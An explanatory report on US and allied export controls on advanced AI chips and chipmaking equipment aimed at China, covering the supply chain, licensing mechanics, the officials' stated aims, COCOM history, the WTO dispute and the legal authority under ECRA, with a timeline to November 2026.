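# Export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment as a tool against China's technology strategy

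## AI chips, the machines that make them, and how export controls work

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending an item, software, technology or service abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict China's access to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan have also limited their own companies' sales of these machines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the American aims include slowing China's progress in advanced chips and hindering military use of those chips. Since January 2026, however, American officials have considered licence applications for some AI chips that they would previously have refused almost automatically.

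Export controls on chips depend on the fact that several of the many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three serious suppliers, all in the United States or countries friendly to it.

### What the chips do

The most widely used AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which the American company Nvidia first sold for computer games. Drawing a scene and running an AI model both require a huge number of small calculations that can be done at the same time, and a GPU does thousands at once while an ordinary processor does a few. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise objects in photographs. Nvidia then shifted its investment towards AI, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

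A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers called weights, which are set during training. The chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next word, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over trillions of words. Running the finished model, called inference, produces an answer one word fragment at a time without changing the weights. The chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each fragment, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. If the memory is slow, an expensive processor sits idle waiting for data. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, points out that no large operator can afford this when each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

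A developer might need a hundred thousand chips to train a large model in about a month. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If it sustains 40% of that in practice, one chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A short-lived US rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of models trained with more operations than that. A hundred thousand chips would need 29 days if they shared the work perfectly, but in practice they would take longer because they must keep exchanging results. A developer with chips a third as fast can in principle buy three times as many and pay for the extra electricity and cabling. After training, the number of chips also limits how many people can use the model at once.

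According to CSIS, the largest data centres in late 2024 had about 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, and centres with a million or more were under discussion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the world's AI computing power equalled about 20 million H100s by May 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculated that the chips in its sales data would draw over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's average consumption, excluding server and building overheads.

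### Who makes what

Nvidia designs chips and has other companies manufacture them. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a summary of company sales data, attributes over 60% of all AI computing power to Nvidia's chips and most of the rest to chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. AMD, another American company, sells competing GPUs. Chip designers everywhere depend on specialised software, much of it from the American firms Cadence and Synopsys. But Nvidia's lead in design gives Washington less leverage over China than its market share suggests, because China has capable designers too. Huawei, the telecommunications company, designs a line of AI chips called Ascend but has trouble getting them made.

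Chips are manufactured in factories called fabs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading manufacturer of other companies' designs, makes Nvidia's most advanced chips. CSIS judged in 2024 that essentially only one company in China, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), could manufacture advanced AI chips. The industry ranks manufacturing generations, or nodes, in nanometres, a figure that once measured the smallest feature on the chip. The most advanced node was 65 nanometres in 2005 and 3 nanometres in 2022, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a review by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. Chips made at smaller nodes fit more computing power into the same area and use less energy for each calculation.

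A fab builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, it deposits a thin film, coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto the coating, etches away the unwanted material and inspects the result. Each step needs its own machine.

Lithography, the step that projects the pattern onto the wafer, has the fewest suppliers in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5-nanometre light to print the finest patterns. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts ASML's 2025 revenue at $27.5 billion, the highest of any chip equipment maker. ASML also leads in the more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that uses 193-nanometre light. A fab without EUV can still print finer patterns by exposing one layer several times with DUV, a technique called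 multipatterning. SMIC used multipatterning to make 7-nanometre chips for Huawei.

The big suppliers of deposition and etching tools are Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan, while the American firm KLA leads in inspection. DQIndia's *Who really controls chip supply?* adds that two Chinese toolmakers, Naura and AMEC, are growing quickly inside China's own fabs. Fabs buy ASML's EUV machines only for advanced chips, but many etching and deposition tools work equally well on chips for cars and chips for data centres. This makes it much harder to write a rule that blocks one use and allows the other.

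AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. HBM comes from a separate set of companies, dominated by SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. CSIS cites an estimate that HBM accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. It also reports that, as of December 2024, Huawei was buying its HBM from the same three firms, with Samsung its largest supplier. The final step, advanced packaging, joins the memory and processor into one unit.

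Analysts call a step like EUV lithography a chokepoint because so few suppliers control it that a country cut off from them cannot quickly find or build a substitute. China had no commercial alternative to ASML for EUV when the controls began. How quickly it could replace the other tools on the list is disputed.

### What a licence requirement does

AI chips and chipmaking tools are dual-use items, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The same computing power can help diagnose disease and model nuclear explosions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the controls on dual-use exports. An exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application with officials from the Defense, Energy and State departments. BIS has 90 days to decide or refer the matter to the President.

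Whether a company gets a licence depends heavily on the rule's review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant supplies enough evidence to change their minds. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way. News reports of a "ban" on selling a chip to China usually refer to a licence requirement with a presumption of denial, so the government can still approve sales. Rules can also contain licence exceptions, which let a company ship without applying if it meets set conditions.

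### Four kinds of control

Kevin Wolf's *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024) sorts export controls by what triggers the licence requirement, and these distinctions recur throughout the debate. Wolf is a trade lawyer who ran the Commerce Department's export administration under President Obama.

A list-based control covers items that a government describes on a control list. The US list sets technical thresholds for AI chips. Nvidia's H100 exceeds them, so selling it to China requires a licence whether the buyer is a weapons laboratory or a hospital. Exporters find such controls easy to apply because they only need to check a chip's specifications, but designers can use the same list to make chips that fall just below the thresholds.

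An end-use control applies to an item because of what the buyer will do with it, even if the item is not on the control list. For example, an American firm can ship a wafer-cleaning machine too ordinary to be listed to a Chinese fab that makes chips for washing machines without a licence, but it needs one if it knows the fab will use the machine to produce advanced chips. The control is weak because it relies on what the exporter knows, and the customer has an incentive to describe its plans as harmless.

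An end-user control depends on who receives the item. The main American instrument is the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and other bodies that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. A component that other Chinese firms can buy without a licence may need one if the customer is Huawei. The control's effectiveness depends on which companies are listed. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government, and BIS did not list the new owner's company, so Honor could buy from American suppliers again.

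A services control restricts what a country's citizens and firms may do for a foreign project, even when no controlled item is involved. An American engineer who maintains a foreign-built machine in an advanced Chinese fab may need a licence although nothing has left the United States. In American law, this is a "US person" control.

Governments can impose any of the four jointly or alone. Wolf calls a control multilateral when it follows from consensus in one of the four standing export control regimes. The regime most relevant to chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members agree on common lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods. Russia is a member, so the consensus rule gives it a veto. Some like-minded states coordinate plurilateral controls outside the regimes, as the United States, the Netherlands and Japan did for chipmaking equipment in 2023. A unilateral control is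 one that a single country imposes on its own, as the United States did at first with its October 2022 rules.

Wolf argues against relying on unilateral controls because they give American firms and their foreign competitors an economic incentive to develop the technology outside the United States, without American parts, until the controls no longer work. He accepts that some unilateral controls are justified and that they lose effectiveness at different rates. The supply chain supports his argument at least for equipment, since a rule that stopped only Applied Materials and Lam from selling to China would shift part of their business to Tokyo Electron.

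### China's semiconductor policy

In 2014 the Chinese government issued a national semiconductor policy with the goal of a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030. The state funds this effort, notably through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which it set up the same year. Chinese policy has also courted foreign suppliers, and American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021. Under a set of policies called military-civil fusion, China seeks to turn commercial advances in chips, AI and other fields to military use. This makes it hard for a foreign seller to tell a civilian customer from a military one. The longer-term aim is technological self-reliance, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Beijing restricts foreign firms' access to its market as Chinese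 firms learn to replace them. The October 2022 export controls cannot have created this drive for self-reliance, since the 2014 policy came eight years earlier, but they may well have sped it up.

### Timeline, 2019 to November 2026

- 2019: The Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China.
- May 2019: BIS put Huawei on the Entity List.
- May 2020: BIS extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology or equipment, to chips for Huawei.
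- December 2020: BIS put SMIC on the Entity List.
- 7 October 2022: BIS released its first China-wide controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.
- July 2023: Japan's controls on advanced chipmaking equipment took effect.
- September 2023: Dutch licence requirements for advanced DUV machines took effect.
- 17 October 2023: BIS tightened the 2022 rules to catch chips that Nvidia had modified for China.
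- 2 December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, and put 140 more entities on the Entity List.
- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.
- April 2025: BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a reduced version of the H100.
- April 2025: China put 16 US entities on its own export control list.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
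- August 2025: BIS approved H20 sales to China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.
- 30 September 2025: BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms own by half or more.
- 10 November 2025: BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year.
- December 2025: President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States.
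- 15 January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- 31 May 2026: Guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed that AI chips for foreign units of China-headquartered companies still needed licences.
- July 2026: US lawmakers moved to put three China-focused export control measures into the annual defence bill, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).
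- 9 November 2026: BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the Affiliates Rule on hold until 10 January 2027.
- 9 November 2026: China prolonged the suspension of its controls on the 16 US entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: A US rule on remote access to AI chips through data centres took effect, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.
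- November 2026: A House committee found that the US government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

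## What counts as a non-traditional objective

Most countries wrote their export control laws to stop weapons from spreading. The October 2022 rule has a wider purpose, and many of the arguments about it come down to whether export controls should serve that purpose at all. Wolf calls the older aims "classical" and defines them by what governments regulate under them:

- weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and missile-related items;
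- conventional military items, and items of importance to terrorists;
- other goods, software and technology, whether purpose-built or dual-use, that have some identifiable relationship to the development, production or use of those weapons.

Most disputes are about what "identifiable relationship" means. A radiation-hardened chip that a missile needs in order to work has such a relationship, but a chip in a commercial data centre has one only if someone can identify the weapon it will help to build.

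Any aim beyond these is non-traditional. *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, an excerpt from Wolf's February 2023 Senate testimony, lists strategic competition, military-civil fusion, human rights abuses committed with commercial technology, supply chain security and the promotion of democracy over authoritarianism. Some human rights controls are traditional. The United States has long controlled instruments of torture, which Wolf counts as a classical foreign policy control, but he treats controls on ordinary commercial products that a government uses for mass surveillance as non-traditional.

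### From COCOM to the October 2022 rule

The word "traditional" is a little misleading, because controls aimed at a rival's overall strength came first. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), an informal body in Paris that restricted trade with the Soviet bloc and, for much of that time, China. Its members wanted to contain the Soviet Union as well as stop particular weapons from spreading. They kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear items, and industrial goods with military potential, such as computers and jet engines. The Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, described the test as "strategic significance", which covered any technology that made an adversary's armed forces more effective. The foundation gave supercomputers as an example.

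COCOM's members argued constantly about how much to restrict. According to Mastanduno's *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (1990), American officials generally favoured broader and deeper restrictions than their allies did. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, estimates that the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and shrank to 118 by July 1958. Members could request exceptions to sell listed items, but these needed unanimous consent. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. By then about half of the requests came from the United States itself, probably because American firms led the world in computers. According to the National Academies, Washington persuaded its partners to stop making exceptions for exports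 to the Soviet Union after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

COCOM disbanded in 1994 and the Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) links Wassenaar's looser design to a period without great-power competition, when most members were thinking of states like North Korea and Iran. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* notes that the founding document rules out directing the arrangement against any state or group of states. Each member also decides for itself whether to grant a licence. The other three export control regimes cover nuclear items, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. Allied governments based their laws largely on these four regimes, so the laws mostly do not extend beyond the classical aims.

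Congress reopened the question in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which requires the government to keep identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security but fall outside the regimes' lists. Neither Congress nor the Trump administration defined those terms. Wolf, who supported the act, says lawmakers were responding mainly to military-civil fusion, China's subsidies and technology acquisition, and human rights abuses.

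However, when BIS imposed its controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it did not use that clause, which would have required it to take public comments first. Instead, it cited urgency and controlled the equipment for "regional stability". Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the reasons as China's military modernisation, including WMD, and human rights abuses. These reasons are largely traditional, but BIS departed from tradition by controlling commercial goods several steps removed from any weapon, for one country, without a multilateral agreement. In Wolf's reading, the Biden administration had come to see China's ability to make such items at all as a national security threat in itself.

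### The aims officials have stated

American officials have described the purpose of the controls in several ways, which can lead to different licensing decisions. Suppose a Chinese hospital wants to buy H100s and BIS could be certain that no soldier or weapons designer would ever use them. An official who only wants to deny military uses should approve the sale, but one who wants to hold back Chinese AI in general should refuse it, because customers like this help a civilian AI industry grow.

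Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the broader aim in September 2022. He said the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones such as advanced logic and memory chips. According to *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the older policy already tried to deny transfers that would cost the United States its advantage in commercial technologies with possible military uses. Sullivan changed how big that advantage was supposed to be. Officials could reach a two-generation lead and then allow some sales, but the new aim sets no point at which they can relax the controls.

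By April 2023 Sullivan was describing the controls as narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance. In October 2024 he said it would be a mistake to return to the Cold War pattern of almost no trade between rivals, according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024). These statements are consistent with the 2022 speech if the large lead applies only to a few technologies, a policy Sullivan called a small yard with a high fence. But chips that tilt the military balance also run a civilian economy, so even narrow controls can have large effects outside the military.

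Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, was blunter. Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023) quotes her telling a defence conference in December 2023 that the United States was a couple of years ahead: "No way are we gonna let them catch up." Martin's *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (2023) reports her insisting at the same event that China could not have the chips, "Period." Taken literally, stopping China from catching up is a more modest goal than Sullivan's, since a steady two-year lead would satisfy it. Three days later, in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), the interviewer read back an earlier remark in which Raimondo had spoken only of keeping chips from the Chinese military. In mid-December she said the aim was to stop China from developing frontier AI models. Companies could not tell which goal to plan around, according to The Wire China's *The Industry View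 of U.S. Export Controls* (2024).

A year later Raimondo told Ward and Fitch (2024, *Raimondo*) that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and that subsidies for American chipmaking mattered more than export controls. Her remarks suggest that she no longer thought export controls alone could keep China from catching up. They do not prove that the controls failed, and she was defending her department's main spending programme at the time.

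Human rights has been one of the official reasons throughout. BIS wrote in 2022 that China used advanced AI surveillance tools to monitor and track its citizens without regard for basic rights. But this is a weak explanation for the rule's scope. Surveillance companies such as SenseTime and Megvii were already on the Entity List, and a control on selected police suppliers and surveillance software would meet the aim without restricting supercomputers or memory factories.

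Critics say Washington is seeking commercial advantage, but the Biden administration denied it. Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, said in April 2023 that security and values were the only motives, according to CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank. Raimondo made that denial harder to believe when she said at the defence conference that economic prosperity mattered as much as military might. If a competitive economy is part of national security, a measure that helps American companies can count as a security measure. The second Trump administration began in January 2025 with an order to close loopholes that let strategic rivals obtain technology. It has since allowed some chip sales in exchange for a share of the revenue, which is hard to place under any of the earlier aims.

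### Two hard cases

The same chip can run a chatbot or simulate a nuclear explosion. In 2015 BIS took the traditional approach to this problem, restricting a specific buyer over a suspected weapons use. It put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List for using American processors and boards in two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, that it believed had a role in nuclear explosive activities. Other Chinese customers could still buy the same parts.

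In 2022 BIS stopped relying on that kind of evidence. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can in theory perform 10^17 operations a second at 64-bit precision, or twice as many at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). Nvidia rates the standard server version of the H100 at up to 6.7 × 10^13 operations a second at 64-bit precision. About 1,500 of them would cross the threshold, and the largest data centres held many times that number in 2024. Almost any installation that can train a leading chatbot is a supercomputer under this definition, regardless of what its owner uses it for.

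Physical simulations have usually needed 64-bit numbers, while AI models run well on 16-bit numbers or shorter ones. A rule meant only to hinder nuclear simulation could have limited 64-bit performance, with little effect on chatbots. BIS instead set its threshold for individual chips with a measure that also counts low-precision arithmetic, so the rule restricts chips because they are good at AI, which suggests that limiting AI was part of the aim. That could still serve a military purpose, since armed forces use AI too. But AI is a general-purpose technology, so the link to weapons is indirect, and few of the systems the rule covers will ever have anything to do with a weapon.

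The second case concerns the activities of US citizens and firms. They already needed a licence to "support" WMD programmes abroad, but generally only if they knew about the weapons use. In 2022 BIS argued that military-civil fusion had made this too hard to find out. It therefore announced that helping to develop or produce advanced chips in China could involve support for WMD, and that Americans needed a licence for it even if they could not determine the end use. CSIS calls this a "novel judgment".

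The judgement is defensible as a statement about risk, because better chips do help with nuclear and missile simulations and some will probably reach weapons laboratories. But it is a stretch to say that this is what an engineer in a memory factory is working on. BIS itself presumed it would deny licences for advanced chipmaking in Chinese-owned factories, but promised case-by-case review for factories in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. A defender can reasonably answer that a South Korean owner is less likely to pass chips to the Chinese military. But that means the concern is about who controls the output, and production alone does not establish the connection to WMD.

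No ally has adopted this reading, as one commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), BIS responded by adjusting the rule so that Americans could more easily work for companies from allied countries, but it did not name any government that agreed with its reading. BIS used a classical WMD power to pursue a largely strategic goal, which shows why the categories are hard to separate in practice.

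### The case for strategic controls

The argument for such controls depends on all four of these premises: advanced computing makes a military stronger, nobody can reliably separate civil from military users in China, cutting off supply slows military use, and the security gained outweighs the harm the controls cause.

Wolf explains the first to foreign audiences by working backwards from a missile. Engineers need supercomputers to modernise it, the supercomputers need advanced chips, making the chips requires special machines, and the machines need people to keep them running. BIS adds uses for AI in military planning, logistics, radar, electronic warfare and autonomous systems. Wolf's audiences often aren't convinced. He reports being asked, "What is the relationship between 128 layer NAND and a nuclear weapon?" (NAND is the kind of memory that stores data in phones and computers.) The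 sceptics also have some historical support, since the United States and the Soviet Union both built hydrogen bombs in the 1950s with computers far weaker than a modern phone. Wolf replies that the new controls concern military advantage, such as whose fighter jets have better electronic warfare systems, and not just whether a country can build a weapon. This is a good reply for computing in general, but it gets weaker with every step back along the chain, because each machine or service further from the missile has more civilian uses, and BIS did not estimate how much military strength any of them adds.

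The premise about separating military from civilian users rests on military-civil fusion, and BIS adds that the Chinese government can demand information and help from companies. Sullivan's claim in *Foreign Affairs* that there is "no meaningful separation" between the military and civilian realms goes too far. BIS wrote in 2022 that China was spending heavily to remove the barriers between its civilian and defence sectors, which implies that barriers remained. The BIS Entity List and the case-by-case review that BIS introduced for some AI chips in January 2026 also rely on officials being able to tell more dangerous customers from less dangerous ones.

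A more careful version of the premise survives this objection, namely that neither an exporter nor BIS can check what happens to a chip after delivery well enough to rely on a customer's promise. The evidence for this version is mixed. One commenter warned BIS in 2023 that Chinese factories might resell whole production lines to military manufacturers. BIS replied that such transfers already needed a licence and that equipment suppliers usually had staff on site. So some monitoring is possible, at least for large machines. But it is harder for staff to follow the thousands of chips a machine makes than to watch the machine itself, and the restrictions on American engineers make it harder to keep them in the most advanced factories, where their monitoring would be most useful.

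COCOM is the obvious historical test of whether denial slows military use. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, holds that export controls played a critical role in the West's success. Lind and Mastanduno are more doubtful. They cite the economist Philip Hanson, who concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities, and Maurice Mountain, who estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain had directed the Pentagon's export control effort, so he was not neutral. A few years later the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits.

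Lind and Mastanduno mainly object that the Soviet Union fell behind mostly because its economy could not absorb and spread the technology it did obtain, whereas China's companies can. If this is right, a chip that leaks through the controls is worth more to China than it was to the Soviet Union, and COCOM's record makes today's controls look more promising than they are. But successfully denying China a machine would also do more damage, because China could have made better use of it. The Soviet case therefore cannot settle how much successful denial would achieve against China, though it does show that some leaks are likely.

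Another problem with this premise is that a government short of chips can supply its weapons laboratories first, leaving civilian companies with most of the shortage. Supporters can respond that modern military AI depends on the engineers, software and trained models of a broad civilian industry, so a shortage there eventually reaches the military. That may well be true, but the effect on the military would take longer, and it would mean that the controls work by holding back the civilian economy. Later sections examine whether the controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking and AI.

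Critics expect the controls to reduce American companies' sales and research money, lead foreign competitors to redesign their products to avoid American parts, and push China to build its own industry sooner. CEPA cites the satellite industry as a precedent. American companies earned more than 60% of the industry's global revenue when Washington restricted satellite exports in the late 1990s, and 41% by 2005. Other things were also affecting that market, so the controls did not cause all of the decline.

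BIS says its controls are targeted and interfere with trade no more than necessary. Yet Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau under Biden, said the United States would "not balance trade with national security". A government that won't balance the two has no way to show that the security gain outweighs the lost trade. It may also lack the information to do so. Wolf told Congress's US-China commission in 2024 that BIS didn't have the resources to evaluate most of its controls properly. Even a small reduction in the chance of losing a war over Taiwan would be worth a great deal of lost revenue, as supporters can argue, but the same argument would justify controls on steel or university admissions. To keep the controls within a small yard, officials need some estimate of how much each one reduces the danger, and this is the least developed part of their case.

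### The charge of protectionism

Many people in allied countries suspect that the controls are really industrial policy to benefit particular American companies, a view Wolf reports hearing at conferences abroad. He thinks people who equate security with weapons look for another motive when a controlled product has no direct link to a weapon. He answers that the motive is national security in a broader sense than the classical one, and that he knows from his work as a lawyer for many American companies that they are not the beneficiaries. CEPA likewise notes that Nvidia and Micron have faced heavy costs.

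On 12 December 2022, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and its commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and practising protectionism. Wolf also says the concept has widened, and the disagreement is over whether the wider version is legitimate.

WTO rules generally forbid members to restrict exports or to discriminate between trading partners, but the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade has a security exception. It lets a member take action that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or in goods that supply a military establishment "directly or indirectly", or is taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. The first two conditions fit the classical aims well. To justify a control on civilian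 data centres, a government would have to read "indirectly" broadly or argue that rivalry with China amounts to an emergency.

The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security. It has long held that each country judges for itself when the security exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, and three days before China filed its complaint, another panel ruled against America's security defence of its steel tariffs. China therefore had a serious legal argument, but winning would have brought it little. Washington had blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019, so the United States could have left the case unresolved by appealing against an unfavourable ruling. The complaint entered consultations, the first stage of a dispute. More than two years later China had not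 asked for a panel, so no WTO body had ruled on the controls.

China's own law also makes it hard to see the country as a defender of a narrow idea of security. CSIS explains that China's 2020 Export Control Law lets Beijing require licences for unlisted items that would endanger "national security or national interests", terms that the law leaves largely undefined. This doesn't rebut the complaint against the United States.

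Wolf's objection to unilateral controls applies especially to protectionist ones. The United States can keep foreign competitors from taking the business only if the other producing countries impose the same control, and no ally will do that just to help American industry. A control with no other justification therefore stays unilateral and harms the American companies it was meant to help.

The harm comes more slowly where there is no good foreign substitute, as with Nvidia's best chips in 2022. Another weakness in the argument is that American companies have different interests. A control that cuts Nvidia off from its Chinese customers may help American AI developers, because their Chinese competitors then have fewer chips. Nvidia's losses therefore don't rule out a commercial motive, though they make it unlikely that the controls were written to benefit Nvidia. Allied governments would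 have no more reason to protect American AI developers than American chipmakers, so Wolf is still right that they will join only if they believe their own security is at stake.

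## How US law reaches items on no list

US law allowed BIS to restrict AI chips in October 2022 even though the chips were on no multilateral list and no ally had agreed to do the same. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the government keep its own control list and restrict unlisted items based on who will receive them or how they will be used. BIS exercises these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

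An exporter has to determine whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that the United States claims jurisdiction over it, and, if so, whether the particular shipment needs a licence. Jurisdiction extends to almost everything in the United States, almost every American-made item anywhere in the world, and a growing range of foreign-made goods. Licence requirements are much narrower. For example, a crate of American screws in a Rotterdam warehouse is subject to the EAR, but its Dutch owner can normally sell it to a Chinese carmaker without a licence. The owner may need one if the buyer is an advanced chip factory.

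### From emergency powers to ECRA

The previous statute, the Export Administration Act of 1979, expired for the last time in 2001, and Congress took 17 years to replace it. Presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president regulate foreign transactions during an emergency, and renewing it every year. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2010), treated IEEPA as sufficient authority to keep enforcing the expired act's restrictions. ECRA replaced this arrangement with a permanent basis for dual-use controls, as the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains.

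ECRA's central provision directs the President to control exports of "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether an American or a foreigner ships them, and certain activities of US persons wherever they are. The provision doesn't define how far that jurisdiction extends, so BIS has set the limits by regulation. ECRA also lets the Commerce Secretary list items, foreign persons and end uses, tell an individual company that it needs a licence, and take any other necessary action that the law doesn't prohibit. Congress's stated purposes include preserving American military superiority and protecting human rights, so the non-traditional aims have some basis in the statute.

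The act's policy statement in the U.S. Code allows controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary. Unilateral controls "should be limited" to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. The government may use the act only to further all ten of its stated objectives, one of which is American leadership in technology. A control that badly damaged American chipmakers would arguably fail that standard.

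But almost nobody outside the government can enforce it. Another section of the U.S. Code exempts ECRA decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law that normally makes agencies publish a draft rule for comment and lets affected parties challenge the result in court. BIS can add an item without another country's consent, a public comment period or proof that foreign companies can't supply a substitute. The government has to explain the change in advance to one committee in each house of Congress, but the act gives neither committee a veto.

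BIS often invites comments anyway, but usually on a rule that is already in force. Its November 2026 rule on data centres took effect on the day of publication and gave the public 60 days to respond, according to Morrison Foerster. The U.S. Code does require notice and comment for controls on emerging and foundational technologies, but BIS chose not to use that route in October 2022. Since both routes lead to the same control list, BIS can largely avoid the requirement by choosing the other one.

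### List entries and letters

BIS added four entries to its list in October 2022: 3A090 for advanced chips, 4A090 for computers containing them, 4D090 for related software and 3B090 for chipmaking equipment. It later folded 3B090 into an older entry. The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter gives the type of item (A for finished goods, B for production equipment, D for software, E for technology). An entry applies when a product matches its specifications and is going to a country for which the entry requires a licence. Products just below the threshold are not covered, and neither are foreign-made products outside US jurisdiction, however powerful they are.

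Under the EAR, BIS can impose a licence requirement on a company by letter. The requirement can take effect the day the letter arrives, whereas a list entry takes months to write. Lawyers call these "is informed" letters because a company needs a licence once BIS "informs" it so. BIS can send one when it decides that a company's exports carry an unacceptable risk of reaching a use or user that the regulations restrict. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the letters as a fairly regular tool for chip and equipment exports to China that often precedes public rules. For example, BIS wrote to Nvidia about the A100 and H100 in August 2022, about six weeks before the October rule.

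A letter binds only its recipient, so a competitor can keep selling the same product until it gets its own letter. BIS can also withdraw letters quickly. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2025 BIS told makers of chip design software that they needed licences for sales to China, then dropped the requirement in July after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets.

### Controls on uses, buyers and people

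The October 2022 end-use rule applies to any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, if the seller knows it will help make advanced chips in China. BIS originally defined advanced chips as logic chips of 16 nanometres or below, DRAM (the working memory in computers) of 18 nanometres or below, and NAND storage of 128 layers or more. BIS changed the definition in December 2024 and again in January 2025, according to CSIS. The rule was a large change because American end-use controls had previously concerned weapons of mass destruction.

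A seller legally knows something if it is aware that it is highly probable, so it can't avoid the rules by not asking. For many listed tools and materials, a seller also needs a licence if it doesn't know whether a Chinese factory makes advanced chips. These controls don't cover a factory whose chips don't meet the definition of advanced. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Changxin Memory Technologies, a Chinese DRAM maker, recalculated its chips' features so that they fell outside the October 2022 controls.

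The Entity List restricts exports to named buyers. A committee of officials from several departments can add a foreign company by majority vote if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that it acts, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests. Each listing sets out which items need a licence, often everything subject to the EAR. Because the Affiliates Rule is on hold, a listed company's subsidiaries can generally still buy unless BIS has listed them too. In September 2025 BIS listed some Chinese firms that it accused of passing controlled equipment to SMIC. Changxin was still not on the list.

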